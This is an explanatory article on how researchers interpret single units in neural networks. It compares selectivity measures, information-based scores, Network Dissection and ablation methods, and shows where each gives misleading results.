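# Selectivity, causal importance and meaning as criteria for what a neuron represents

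## What it means to interpret a single unit

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many small components, called neurons or units, that pass numbers to one another. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the network as a whole can perform a task, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Programmers don't decide what each unit should do, and any specialization among the units is a by-product of training. Interpreting a unit means working out, after training, what that unit does in the network.

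Researchers often report that a unit "represents" something, such as a dog, a curve or a favourable product review. They may mean that the unit responds to dogs and to little else, that switching the unit off makes the network worse at recognising dogs, or that the unit's activity carries the information that a dog is present and later parts of the network rely on it. These claims need separate evidence, and much of the dispute about single units comes from people offering evidence for one as if it established another.

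### Units, layers and directions

*CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020), an interactive tool for beginners, uses a very small image classifier called Tiny VGG for its lessons. Tiny VGG sorts colour photographs of 64 by 64 pixels into ten classes, including koala, red panda, espresso and school bus. It gets only 70.8% of its validation images right, but it has all the parts that matter here.

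The network works in layers, stages that each take the previous stage's output as their input. Most of the work happens in convolutional layers, which in Tiny VGG have ten units apiece. Each unit has a small grid of weights, a kernel, for every input it receives. The kernel slides across the image. At each position the unit multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. A final step, the rectifier or ReLU, replaces any negative result with zero:

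$$a_k(x,y) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} w_{k,c}(i,j)\; a_c(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

Here $k$ is the unit, $b_k$ is its bias, $c$ runs over the units of the previous layer (or over red, green and blue in the first layer), and $i,j$ run over the cells of the kernel. The unit's activation at a position is the sum, or 0 if the sum is negative. Because the unit applies the same weights at every position, it produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image matches the kernel's pattern. To get a single activation per photograph, researchers usually take the map's average or maximum.

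Tiny VGG shrinks its maps between some of the layers and ends with ten maps of 13 by 13, or 1,690 numbers. Each of the ten output units takes a weighted sum of all 1,690, and a function called softmax turns the ten sums into probabilities that add up to one. Training ties each output unit to a class chosen in advance, such as "koala" or "espresso". The units in the middle need interpreting because nobody assigned them a meaning.

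The middle layers of larger classifiers show some order. One example is GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a post announcing a longer *Distill* article of the same title, reports that the network's early layers detect edges, and later layers detect textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

A unit is also a special case of a direction in a layer's activation space. Averaging each of the ten maps in a layer turns one photograph into ten numbers, the coordinates of a point in a ten-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of the units, and the activation along it is $v_1a_1 + v_2a_2 + \dots + v_{10}a_{10}$. A single unit is the direction in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Combinations of units can be just as easy to name as single units. In the *Distill*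 article *Feature Visualization* (2017), adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit gives a direction whose ideal image is a black-and-white mosaic.

Ten units define infinitely many directions, and one reason to study the units is that they may be interpretable more often than other directions. The evidence available in 2017 was mixed. Szegedy and colleagues had found random directions to be as meaningful as units, while Bau, Zhou and colleagues had found units interpretable more often. *Feature Visualization* reports experience between these two findings, in which random directions were often interpretable, but less often than units.

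Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, offer a reason why a single unit could be worth examining, though no guarantee that any given one is. A brain cell cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. Suppose two cells have to carry two independent quantities. If each cell carries a mixture of both, the pair must fire more overall to keep their rates from going negative, so giving each cell one quantity uses the least energy. Rectified units in an artificial network cannot go negative either, and training penalties on large weights or activations play a role similar to energy use. One quantity per unit is the most efficient arrangement only when, roughly, extreme values of one quantity occur alongside extreme values of the other. Whittington and Dorrell also describe their wider thesis about brains as far from substantiated.

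### How a unit gets its name

The simplest way to interpret a unit is to run a large set of images through the network and look at the few dozen that activate the unit most. If they are all dogs, the unit gets the label "dog". But photographs of dogs also contain grass, collars and carpets, and the top images don't show whether the unit depends on the dogs or on one of these other things.

The alternative is to make an image instead of finding one. In activation maximisation the researcher looks for

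$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} f(x) \quad \text{subject to } \lVert x \rVert = 1,$$

where $f(x)$ is the unit's activation for image $x$ and the constraint stops the search from simply making every pixel more intense. The search starts from random noise. At each step the computer works out how a small change to every pixel would alter the activation, nudges the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Anything that appears in the final picture is there because it drove the unit up, which is the attraction of the method: it separates causes of the activation from things that merely accompany them.

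An unconstrained search for images that strongly excite a unit tends to produce fine, meaningless patterns that never occur in photographs. Practitioners therefore constrain the search by penalising fine detail, by shifting, rotating and rescaling the picture between steps so that only robust patterns survive, or by allowing only images that a second network rates as realistic. A strong enough constraint produces very good pictures, but it becomes hard to tell what came from the unit and what came from the constraint.

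One GoogLeNet unit in *Feature Visualization* shows how easy it is to mislabel a unit. Its optimised image had eyes and downward-curving edges, and a reasonable person would have called it a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. *Feature Visualization* then generated several images at once, with an added term that rewarded them for differing from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges curving upward, but they all showed fur. Real photographs supported this broader reading, and those that activated the unit included one of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of a dog's coat.

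Another unit in the same network responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars, so no single name fit it. A unit's strongest responses also show only part of its behaviour. Most of its activations may be moderate, and a page of top images leaves these out. Researchers can fill this gap by sampling photographs from the whole range of activations, whereas optimisation normally produces only images that activate the unit extremely strongly.

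### From grandmother cells to the cat neuron

The practice of naming a cell after the stimulus it responds to most strongly is much older than deep learning. Neurophysiologists had long recorded from one nerve cell at a time, presenting stimuli and noting which made it fire. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues reported that the frog's retina had five classes of output cell, each responding to its own specific pattern in space and time. The physiologist Horace Barlow had worked on the same cells, and in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969) he recalled that at first he did not believe much of the report. By then, however, he described the cells as performing "feature extraction", the engineers' term for the first step in recognising a pattern.

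Three years later, Barlow's *Single Units and Sensation* turned this kind of finding into five "dogmas", which he called speculative. The first is that the single cell is the right level at which to understand the nervous system. The second is that sensory systems represent the world as completely as they can with as few active cells as possible. The third is that each sensory cell has a "trigger feature", which development and experience match to regularities in the stimulation it receives. The fourth is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level cells, each standing for something about as complex as the events a word stands for. The fifth is that the faster such a cell fires, the higher the certainty that its trigger feature is present. This last dogma goes well beyond recording what excites a cell, because it treats firing as a signal about the world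 that could be right or wrong.

The extreme version of the idea is the "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traced the phrase to a comic story that Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 cells in the brain that respond only to a mother, however she is shown. He removes all of them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. When interviewed afterward, Portnoy remembers the blintzes he ate but cannot say who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. The story is a joke, but identifying cells by their responses, removing them and checking what the patient has lost is a sound procedure.

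The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed the same idea in 1967, calling the cells "gnostic" units. Soon afterwards, Gross and his colleagues found cells in the monkey's temporal cortex that fired selectively to hands and faces, and many people took these as confirmation. Gross pointed out that most of these cells do not meet the strict definition, because even the most selective face cells usually respond to a variety of faces, though more weakly. Barlow also rejected the single grandmother cell, because he thought one cell could not capture all the dimensions of a percept. He proposed a small group of cells instead, which he called "cardinal" cells because there are more cardinals than popes.

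Evidence from brain damage has not supported the idea of grandmother cells, but it is weaker evidence against them than it looks. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) reports finding no recorded case of a patient losing the ability to recognise just one highly familiar object, and treats this as evidence against grandmother cells having any causal effect. But the usual version of the theory has many copies of each grandmother cell, and Gross noted that losing one or two might change nothing. A patient whose injury spared a few copies could still recognise their grandmother, and an injury large enough to destroy every copy would probably destroy a great deal else.

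The concept of a grandmother cell was also too vague for any recording to confirm. Nobody settled whether the cell was supposed to encode a person's own grandmother or any grandmother, or whether it encoded her face alone or also her voice and the smell of her house. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, attributes the concept's appeal to three findings that together seemed to support it: cells respond selectively, specialised cells cluster together, and responses grow more specialised at higher stages of processing.

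In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011, presented at a conference in 2012), Le, Ranzato and colleagues took inspiration from "grandmother neurons" and asked whether a network could learn such a neuron from unlabelled images. They trained a nine-layer network to reproduce its own input, using one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, on 1,000 machines for three days. They then tested every unit as a face detector, trying 20 thresholds between its lowest and highest activation and keeping the one that best separated faces from other images. The best unit classified 81.7% of 37,000 test images correctly, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". The best unit for cat faces reached 74.8%, also against a baseline of 64.8%.

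That unit became known as the cat neuron. Choosing the best of many units on the test images slightly inflates its measured accuracy, but the same search through an untrained copy of the network gave only 66.0% for cats, so training accounts for most of the gain. Both naming methods agreed: the unit's top images were cats, and the optimised image looked like a cat's face. Still, the unit was wrong about a quarter of the time, so it was far from a grandmother cell. The network as a whole had learned something useful, since starting from it raised accuracy on a 22,000-category task from 13.6% to 15.8%. But Le and colleagues did not report switching the cat neuron off, so their experiments don't show how much of that improvement, if any, depended on it.

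Researchers have continued to identify units they can name, including the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in a language model in 2017, but units tied exclusively to one concept are hard to find. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) reports a search through the 2,304 units of TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, for units tied to a single group of medical diagnoses in emergency-department records. On a scale where 1 would mean an exclusive tie, the highest score was 0.73, and most units showed no marked preference.

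### Three questions about a dog unit

Suppose a classifier like Tiny VGG has dogs among its classes. One unit in its last convolutional layer has dogs in all twenty of the images that activate it most, and somebody has labelled it the dog unit.

A unit's selectivity describes which inputs make it fire. The images that activate it most strongly are a start, but if they show dogs, for example, a researcher also needs to check how the unit responds to wolves, cats, fur coats and empty lawns. The researcher can determine selectivity by observing the network, without changing anything in it.

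To test a unit's causal importance, a researcher ablates it, which means fixing its activation at zero or at its average, and counts the new errors the network makes. The result depends on the other units as much as on this one, because they may be able to do the same job. The surgeon in Lettvin's story removed every mother cell because any that remained could still have represented the mother.

We can ask what information the unit's activity carries for the rest of the network. Later layers receive only numbers computed from the photograph, not the photograph itself. If a high activation from this unit leads them to raise the probability of "dog", the activity arguably means *dog*. If it raises the probabilities of "koala" and "red panda" just as much, *fur* looks like the better reading. Firing at a spoon is an error if the activity means *dog* or *fur*, but correct if it means *brown,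 hair-like texture*. The same images excite the unit on every reading, so we cannot choose between the readings by listing those images.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to another. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that selectivity and causal contribution "answer different questions", and they separately distinguish the information present in a network from the information that its later computations use. Neuroscientists took decades to draw these distinctions, moving from face cells to the joint activity of whole populations and to experiments that silenced or stimulated the cells. Hu and colleagues describe later research on image classifiers as following much the same path, from units that seemed to detect objects to DeepMind's 2018 neuron-deletion study, which found that selectivity was a poor guide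 to importance.

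## What selectivity measures

Few units respond to only one kind of thing, so measuring a unit's selectivity means reducing a mixture of strong and weak responses to a number. Researchers have invented many ways to do this, which often give conflicting results for the same unit.

### The class selectivity index

DeepMind's neuron-deletion study used one of the simplest measures. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted it from the indices that neuroscientists use for brain cells. They ran a classifier on its test images, averaged each unit's activation over the images of each class, and calculated

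$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation for the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activation across all the other classes. A convolutional unit's activation was first averaged over its whole feature map, so where in the image the unit fires makes no difference.

The selectivity index is 0 for a unit with the same mean activation for every class and 1 for a unit that fires for only one class, because $\mu_{-\max}$ is then zero. If a unit's mean activation for its best class is twice its average for the other classes, the index is one third.

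These limits hold only when activations cannot go negative, as after a ReLU. If the mean for the other classes falls below zero, the index can exceed 1. *Feature contamination* (2024) uses a variant that avoids this by taking absolute values in the denominator, and adds a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. The variant also compares the best class with the average of all classes, including the best one. With ten classes, a unit that fires for just one scores 9/11, or 0.82, instead of 1, so two papers can report different selectivity for identical behaviour.

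### Selective units and informative units

Another way to score a unit is to ask how much its activation would tell an observer who could not see the image. Information theory measures the observer's uncertainty as entropy, $H(s) = -\sum_i p(s_i)\log_2 p(s_i)$, where $p(s_i)$ is the probability of class $s_i$. With ten equally common classes the entropy is $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. The mutual information between the class $s$ and the unit's response $r$ is the amount by which seeing the response reduces that uncertainty on average:

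$$I(s;r) = H(s) - H(s\mid r)$$

Suppose one of the ten classes is "dog". Unit A fires at 10 for dogs and at 0 for the other nine classes, so its class selectivity index is (10 − 0)/(10 + 0) = 1. When it fires, which happens for a tenth of the images, the observer knows the class. When it doesn't fire, nine classes remain possible, which leaves $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits, of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.9 × 3.17 = 2.85 bits, so unit A carries 0.47 bits about the class.

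Unit B fires at 10 for dogs and four other classes, and at 0 for the remaining five. Four of the nine classes other than dogs therefore excite it fully, so $\mu_{-\max}$ is 40/9, or 4.44, and the index is 5.56/14.44, or about 0.38. (Its five classes tie for first place, so choosing another as the best would give the same result.) Whether it fires or not, unit B narrows ten possibilities to five, which is 1 bit. Unit A is more selective but less informative, because it is silent nine times out of ten and its silence rules out very little.

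This also happens in trained networks. Morcos and colleagues compared image classifiers trained with and without batch normalization, which rescales the units' activations to a standard range. Batch normalization lowered the units' class selectivity but raised their mutual information with the class, so which networks had units more closely tied to the classes depends on the measure. Morcos and colleagues repeated their experiments with mutual information because, as they acknowledged, a unit with a little information about every class would have a low selectivity index.

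Mutual information has limitations too. Unit B carries 1 bit whether its five classes are all animals or a mix of animals, drinks and vehicles, although people would be inclined to name the unit only in the first case. Real activations also vary continuously, so researchers often sort them into bins before estimating the information, which can bias the result.

### Sensitivity, specificity and invariance

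Neuroscientists have also used one vocabulary for several different relations between a cell and the world. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, separate three of them with the same mathematics:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)} \qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)} \qquad \text{invariance}=1-\frac{I(n;r\mid s)}{H(r\mid s)}$$

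Here $s$ is any feature of interest, $r$ is the neural response and $n$ is the other features. Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about $s$ that the response removes. Specificity is the share of the response's variation that $s$ accounts for. Both terms mean something different in medical testing. Invariance is high if the other features explain little of the variation in the response that remains once we know $s$. Pohl and colleagues add a fourth dimension, functionality, which concerns whether the rest of the brain uses the response.

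The scores for units A and B depend heavily on which feature we choose as $s$:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 0.38 |
| Information about which of the ten classes is present | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Sensitivity to which class is present | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Specificity to which class is present | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitivity to whether a dog is present | 1 | 0.23 |
| Specificity to whether a dog is present | 1 | 0.11 |

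If the feature is the class, with its ten possible values, both units have perfect specificity, since the class fully determines each unit's response, but unit B is more sensitive. If the feature is whether the image shows a dog, unit A has perfect specificity and sensitivity, and unit B scores badly. The class selectivity index is closer to this yes-or-no version, because it measures how far a unit's response to one chosen class stands apart from its responses to the others.

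Neither unit has an invariance score, because the class fully determines how each one responds. Suppose a unit C fires only for dogs photographed outdoors, and half the photographs in every class were taken outdoors. Its class selectivity index is still 1, but its invariance to setting is 0, because the setting alone determines which dog photographs it fires for. A unit that fired for a random half of the dog photographs and nothing else would have the same index but an invariance of 1.

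### Matching a unit to part of an image

All these scores use a single response for each image. Where in the image a unit fires can also be informative. A unit that fires on the lamp in a photograph of a bedroom, for example, is probably not a bedroom detector. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used this location information to label units automatically. They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel, and colours had been labelled automatically.

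The procedure first finds the activation that a unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all the images. It then enlarges the unit's feature map to the size of the image and keeps the regions above that threshold. Finally it compares the unit's regions, $M_k$, with the regions $L_c$ that carry the label for concept $c$:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

This score, the intersection over union, is the area where the unit fires and the concept is present divided by the area where either is true, with both areas summed over the images. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04. That cut-off is lenient, but common concepts can't score very high. The unit's regions cover only about 0.5% of the total area, so a concept that covers a tenth of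 that area could score at most about 0.05.

In AlexNet, an early image classifier, people judged 71% of the automatic labels for units in the last convolutional layer to be good descriptions, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues also replaced the 256 units of the last convolutional layer with random combinations of them, chosen so that no information was lost. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, which is their evidence that units are easier to interpret than random directions.

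Network Dissection can label a unit as an object detector even if the unit is poor at detecting that object. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested units that the method had classed as object detectors in two other networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The units missed many images of their objects and fired for many images of other things.

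### Four scores for the same units

*Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest demonstration that the choice of measure matters. It compared four measures on AlexNet, using 721,536 photographs from 1,000 classes that the network had labelled correctly. These included the class selectivity index and precision, here the share of a unit's 100 most activating images that belong to the same class. Top-class selectivity was the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than any image from any other class does. If that share is 100%, the unit is "localist", a strict version of the grandmother cell.

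| Average over units | Last convolutional layer | First fully connected layer | Second fully connected layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 9.6% | 12.1% | 15.4% |
| Top-class selectivity | under 0.25% | under 0.25% | under 0.25% |
| Localist units | none | none | none |

A unit with an index of 0.85 for one class can score almost as high for another. When Gale and colleagues recalculated the index for each unit's second-best class, the averages hardly changed, at 0.46, 0.82 and 0.83. One unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among its top 100 images was orangutans, with 14.

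The large number of classes accounts for much of this. A unit that fires equally for $k$ out of $C$ classes, and not at all for the rest, has an index of $(C-k)/(C+k-2)$. With ten classes and $k=5$, the index is 0.38, the same as unit B's. With 1,000 classes, a unit could fire equally for 80 of them and still score 0.85.

Precision can also mislead. For the unit with the highest precision in AlexNet's first fully connected layer, 95 of the 100 images that activated it most strongly showed monarch butterflies. But its most common response to a monarch was zero, and the other monarch photographs were scattered across its whole range of activation, so most monarchs did not excite it strongly. A researcher who looked only at the top 100 images would miss this and call the unit a monarch detector.

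Gale and colleagues also constructed artificial cases with ten classes of 100 images. A unit that responds to only one of the 1,000 images has an index of 1, the same as a perfect grandmother cell. A unit that responds strongly to every image, but slightly more strongly to all those in one class, has an index of 0.06 but a top-class selectivity of 100%.

The strict measures err in the other direction, by understating selectivity. AlexNet has an output unit trained to identify goldfinches, and nearly every goldfinch photograph activates it more strongly than most other photographs do. Yet its top-class selectivity, measured before the final softmax, is only 8.4%. With hundreds of thousands of competing images, a few strong responses to other things are enough to lower the score sharply. The tiny scores in AlexNet's hidden layers therefore do not show that those units' responses are unrelated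 to class. Gale and colleagues concluded that the field needed better measures.

Statistical tests don't remove the disagreement. *Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) compared four standard criteria for face selectivity in a network trained to recognise both faces and objects. When each position in the feature maps was scored separately, a simple ratio of responses classed up to 20% of positions as face-selective, while the other three criteria classed at most 3%. When whole feature maps were scored, d-prime, which compares the gap between two sets of responses with their spread, classed the most as selective, up to 35%. However, given the same number of feature maps, a simple classifier identified individual faces about equally well whichever criterion was used to choose them.

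### Inputs, labels and the range of responses

Every selectivity score describes a unit's behaviour on a particular set of inputs. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, ran Network Dissection twice on the same scene classifier, using two different parts of Broden. Of the 123 units they labelled, 60 received very different names in the two runs. One was labelled a pool-table unit with the first set of images and a horse unit with the second. The two sets differ a good deal in content, with dogs appearing in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other. Some of these units may respond to both things, but the concept chosen with one set usually scored below the 0.04 cut-off on the other.

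Measured selectivity depends on the available labels as much as on the images. Network Dissection cannot find a unit's concept if nobody has labeled it, and the class selectivity index depends on the classifier's categories. If unit B's five classes were five breeds of dog, merging them into one class would raise its index from 0.38 to 1 without changing any activations.

A selectivity score also depends on the number of labels. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) rescales a unit's mutual information with each concept to lie between 0 and 1, then defines its selectivity for a concept as the value for that concept divided by the sum of the values for every concept on the list. A unit with equal values for all concepts would score 1/24 on a list of 24 concepts and 1/354 on a list of 354. When the paper applies the measure to medical diagnoses, the scores form two clusters,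 with broad diagnostic groups scoring higher than narrow diagnoses, largely because there are fewer broad groups to include in the sum.

A neuron's measured selectivity also depends on which responses are counted. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off the units of an image classifier, ResNet-50, one at a time and measured how much the network's output changed on each image. The 0.2% of images that activated a unit most accounted for only about 1.5% of the unit's total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. One unit responded most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it also responded to dogs and similar animals, which could not have been seen from its top images alone.

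Counting only strong responses also makes it hard to choose between a narrow label and a broad one. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a unit that fires for pets and a test set of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Every image that excites the unit fits both "pet" and "animal", so checking only those images gives both labels a perfect score. Checking whether every image that fits the label excites the unit gives a perfect score to "dog", "cat" and "pet". Intersection over union gives 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog", 0.5 to "animal" and 0.33 to "cat".

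Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures of how well a label fits a unit. They took the correct label for a unit and either randomly removed it from half the inputs that carried it or randomly added it to enough other inputs to double the number that carried it. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five did, including intersection over union and correlation. Correlation failed when half the sampled inputs came from the unit's strongest activations, a common way to save effort when testing units in language models.

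Another failed measure was the difference between a unit's mean activation for labelled inputs and for all others, which is essentially the numerator of the class selectivity index. Removing half the labels often left this difference almost unchanged, for the same reason that unit B's mean activation is as high for dogs alone as for all five of its classes.

### Selectivity in words

A language model can describe what a neuron responds to without relying on a fixed list of labels. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, used this approach for 643 neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys: 438 in V1, the first cortical stage of vision, and 205 in V4, a middle stage. Because a monkey can view only a limited number of pictures, they used "digital twins", networks trained to predict each neuron's firing, to estimate its response to 1.2 million photographs.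 Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro described the 15 photographs predicted to excite the neuron most and condensed the descriptions into a hypothesis about what the neuron responds to. For neurons with enough baseline activity to suppress, it did the same with the 15 photographs predicted to produce the weakest responses.

Lad and colleagues then had an image generator draw pictures from each hypothesis, and shifted, rotated and rescaled them to suit the neuron. For 96% of V4 neurons, the best picture produced a predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural photographs. Random photographs adjusted the same way did so for 9%. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked almost as well in V4, but in V1 they succeeded for only 57% of the neurons tested, compared with 24% for random photographs. Language may not be precise enough to describe the exact angles and spacings that matter in V1.

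These results are strong evidence that the described features excite the neurons, but weaker evidence that nothing else does. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that tests with generated images favour descriptions that are too narrow, because the generator draws only what the description mentions. If a V4 neuron fired for both eyes and bicycle wheels, the description "eyes" could still pass. The method also starts from the extremes of each neuron's range, so it could miss moderate responses to other things. The responses to the new pictures are all predictions by the digital twins, and Lad and colleagues have yet to check them by showing the pictures to monkeys.

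## What ablation measures

To measure a unit's causal importance, a researcher ablates the unit, runs the test inputs again and calculates

$$\text{importance} = S(\text{intact network}) - S(\text{ablated network})$$

where $S$ is a score such as accuracy. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, did this to a small network that read handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. Removing one of the 20 units in its first hidden layer cost 44.5 percentage points, while removing another cost 1.4.

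The result of an ablation depends on the units and on the experimenter, who chooses what to remove, what value to replace it with, which inputs to test and which score to compare. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave these choices implicit, although they change the result.

### The unit, the inputs and the score

Even removing the right thing can be difficult, especially in a language model. Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Their layers contain attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which are ordinary layers of neurons. Each head and MLP block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and the final total determines a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

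*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) found that a natural way to program the removal of one head zeroes values only after the layer has mixed all its heads together. The resulting importance scores were almost unrelated to those from a corrected version (a correlation of 0.057), and the top five heads under the two methods did not overlap.

The choice of inputs matters because setting a unit to zero can only change the network's output on inputs where the unit is active. Unit A from the previous section fires at 10 for dogs and at 0 for nine other classes. Setting it to zero changes nothing for those nine classes, so its importance is exactly zero on a test set without dogs.

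The measured effect of an ablation also depends on the score. Suppose an ablation lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.6. Accuracy stays the same because "dog" is still the network's top answer, but the logarithm of the probability falls. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* used that logarithm and the corrected removal, and ranked 144 heads almost identically on two separate sets of inputs.

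### The replacement value

An activation must have some value, so a researcher ablates a unit by replacing its activation with another value. The usual replacements are zero, the unit's mean activation over a set of inputs, or a resampled value, which is the unit's activation on another input chosen at random. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting the activation into a constant and a varying part, $a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. Mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$, the part that depends on the input, while zero ablation also removes $\mu$.

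Mean ablation can do more damage than zeroing a unit. With ten equally common classes, unit A's mean is 1, a value it never takes. Zeroing the unit affects only the dog photographs, whereas fixing it at 1 gives later layers a faint sign of a dog in every photograph. Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two replacements in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the mean did significantly more damage than zero. The reason may be similar, since a rectified unit's mean may be a rare value for it, while zero is an ordinary one. They used zero in all their other ablation experiments.

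In transformers, replacing activations with zero is usually considered the harsher choice. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that every component writes to the shared residual stream, so removing even an irrelevant component's usual output can push later components outside their normal range. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) measured the difference in three language models and an image classifier, ViT, by ablating a random half of the neurons in the attention layers. It also tested a fourth replacement, the "peak", which is each neuron's most common activation.

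| Accuracy (%) | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resampled | 26.0–29.9 | 17.9–27.0 | 16.1–24.8 | 39.3 |

Zero ablation and mean ablation had similar effects because most of these neurons have activations centred on zero. Resampling did the most damage, but most of the resampled values came from inputs made of random characters, tokens or pixels, which are stranger than the inputs researchers normally resample from.

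Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement can do harm. "Deletion" is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. "Spoofing" is the insertion of false or contradictory information, such as unit A's faint dog in a photograph of a bus. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant that does the least damage:

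$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,L\big(M(x;\,a),\,M(x)\big)\,\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, $M(x;a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two are. A constant cannot carry information about the input, so any damage from zero, the mean or resampling beyond that from the best constant must be spoofing. The experiment used GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences whose correct continuation is one of two names. For the median component, the damage from the best constant was 11.1% of the damage from zero, 33.0% of that from the mean and 17.7% of that from resampling. By this measure, about nine-tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from the replacement value.

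*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts the replacements on a common scale. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for a true statement and 1 for a matching false one. The midpoint, 2, favours neither. The value for the statement being tested is a dose of +1, the midpoint is 0, and the value for its opposite is −1. If the true statement is being tested, zeroing the neuron gives a dose of −2, which makes the statement look falser than the matching false one. The dose from zero, the mean or a resampled value varies between pairs of statements, and the experimenter does not control it.

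Researchers now tend to prefer counterfactual replacement where a task allows it. This method replaces an activation with the one from a matched input that differs only in the detail under study, such as the same sentence with other names. Li and Janson cite two methodological reviews that recommend it. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) used it because zero ablation and mean ablation can both push activations outside their normal range, then repeated one analysis with all three methods. However, many tasks have no natural matched input, and even a matched input may carry useful information about the original. Zero ablation therefore remains common, sometimes with mean ablation as a check.

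### Redundancy, necessity and sufficiency

A unit can carry information that the network needs and still score zero for importance. Suppose units 1 and 2 both have an activation of 1 when a dog is present and 0 otherwise, and a later part of the network computes

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - a_1 - a_2)$$

The output $y$ reports a dog if at least one of the two units is active.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
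|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, intact network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog, unit 1 removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog, unit 2 removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog, both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No dog, intact network | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No dog, unit 1 driven to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Researchers test whether a unit is necessary for a behaviour by removing it, and whether it is sufficient by driving it. Suppose two units respond to dogs and either can produce the same output. Removing one has no effect, but removing both destroys the behaviour, so neither is necessary on its own. Each is sufficient, because setting it to 1 produces the output even without a dog. Researchers who study larger groups of components also call a group sufficient if it can reproduce the behaviour when everything else is ablated.

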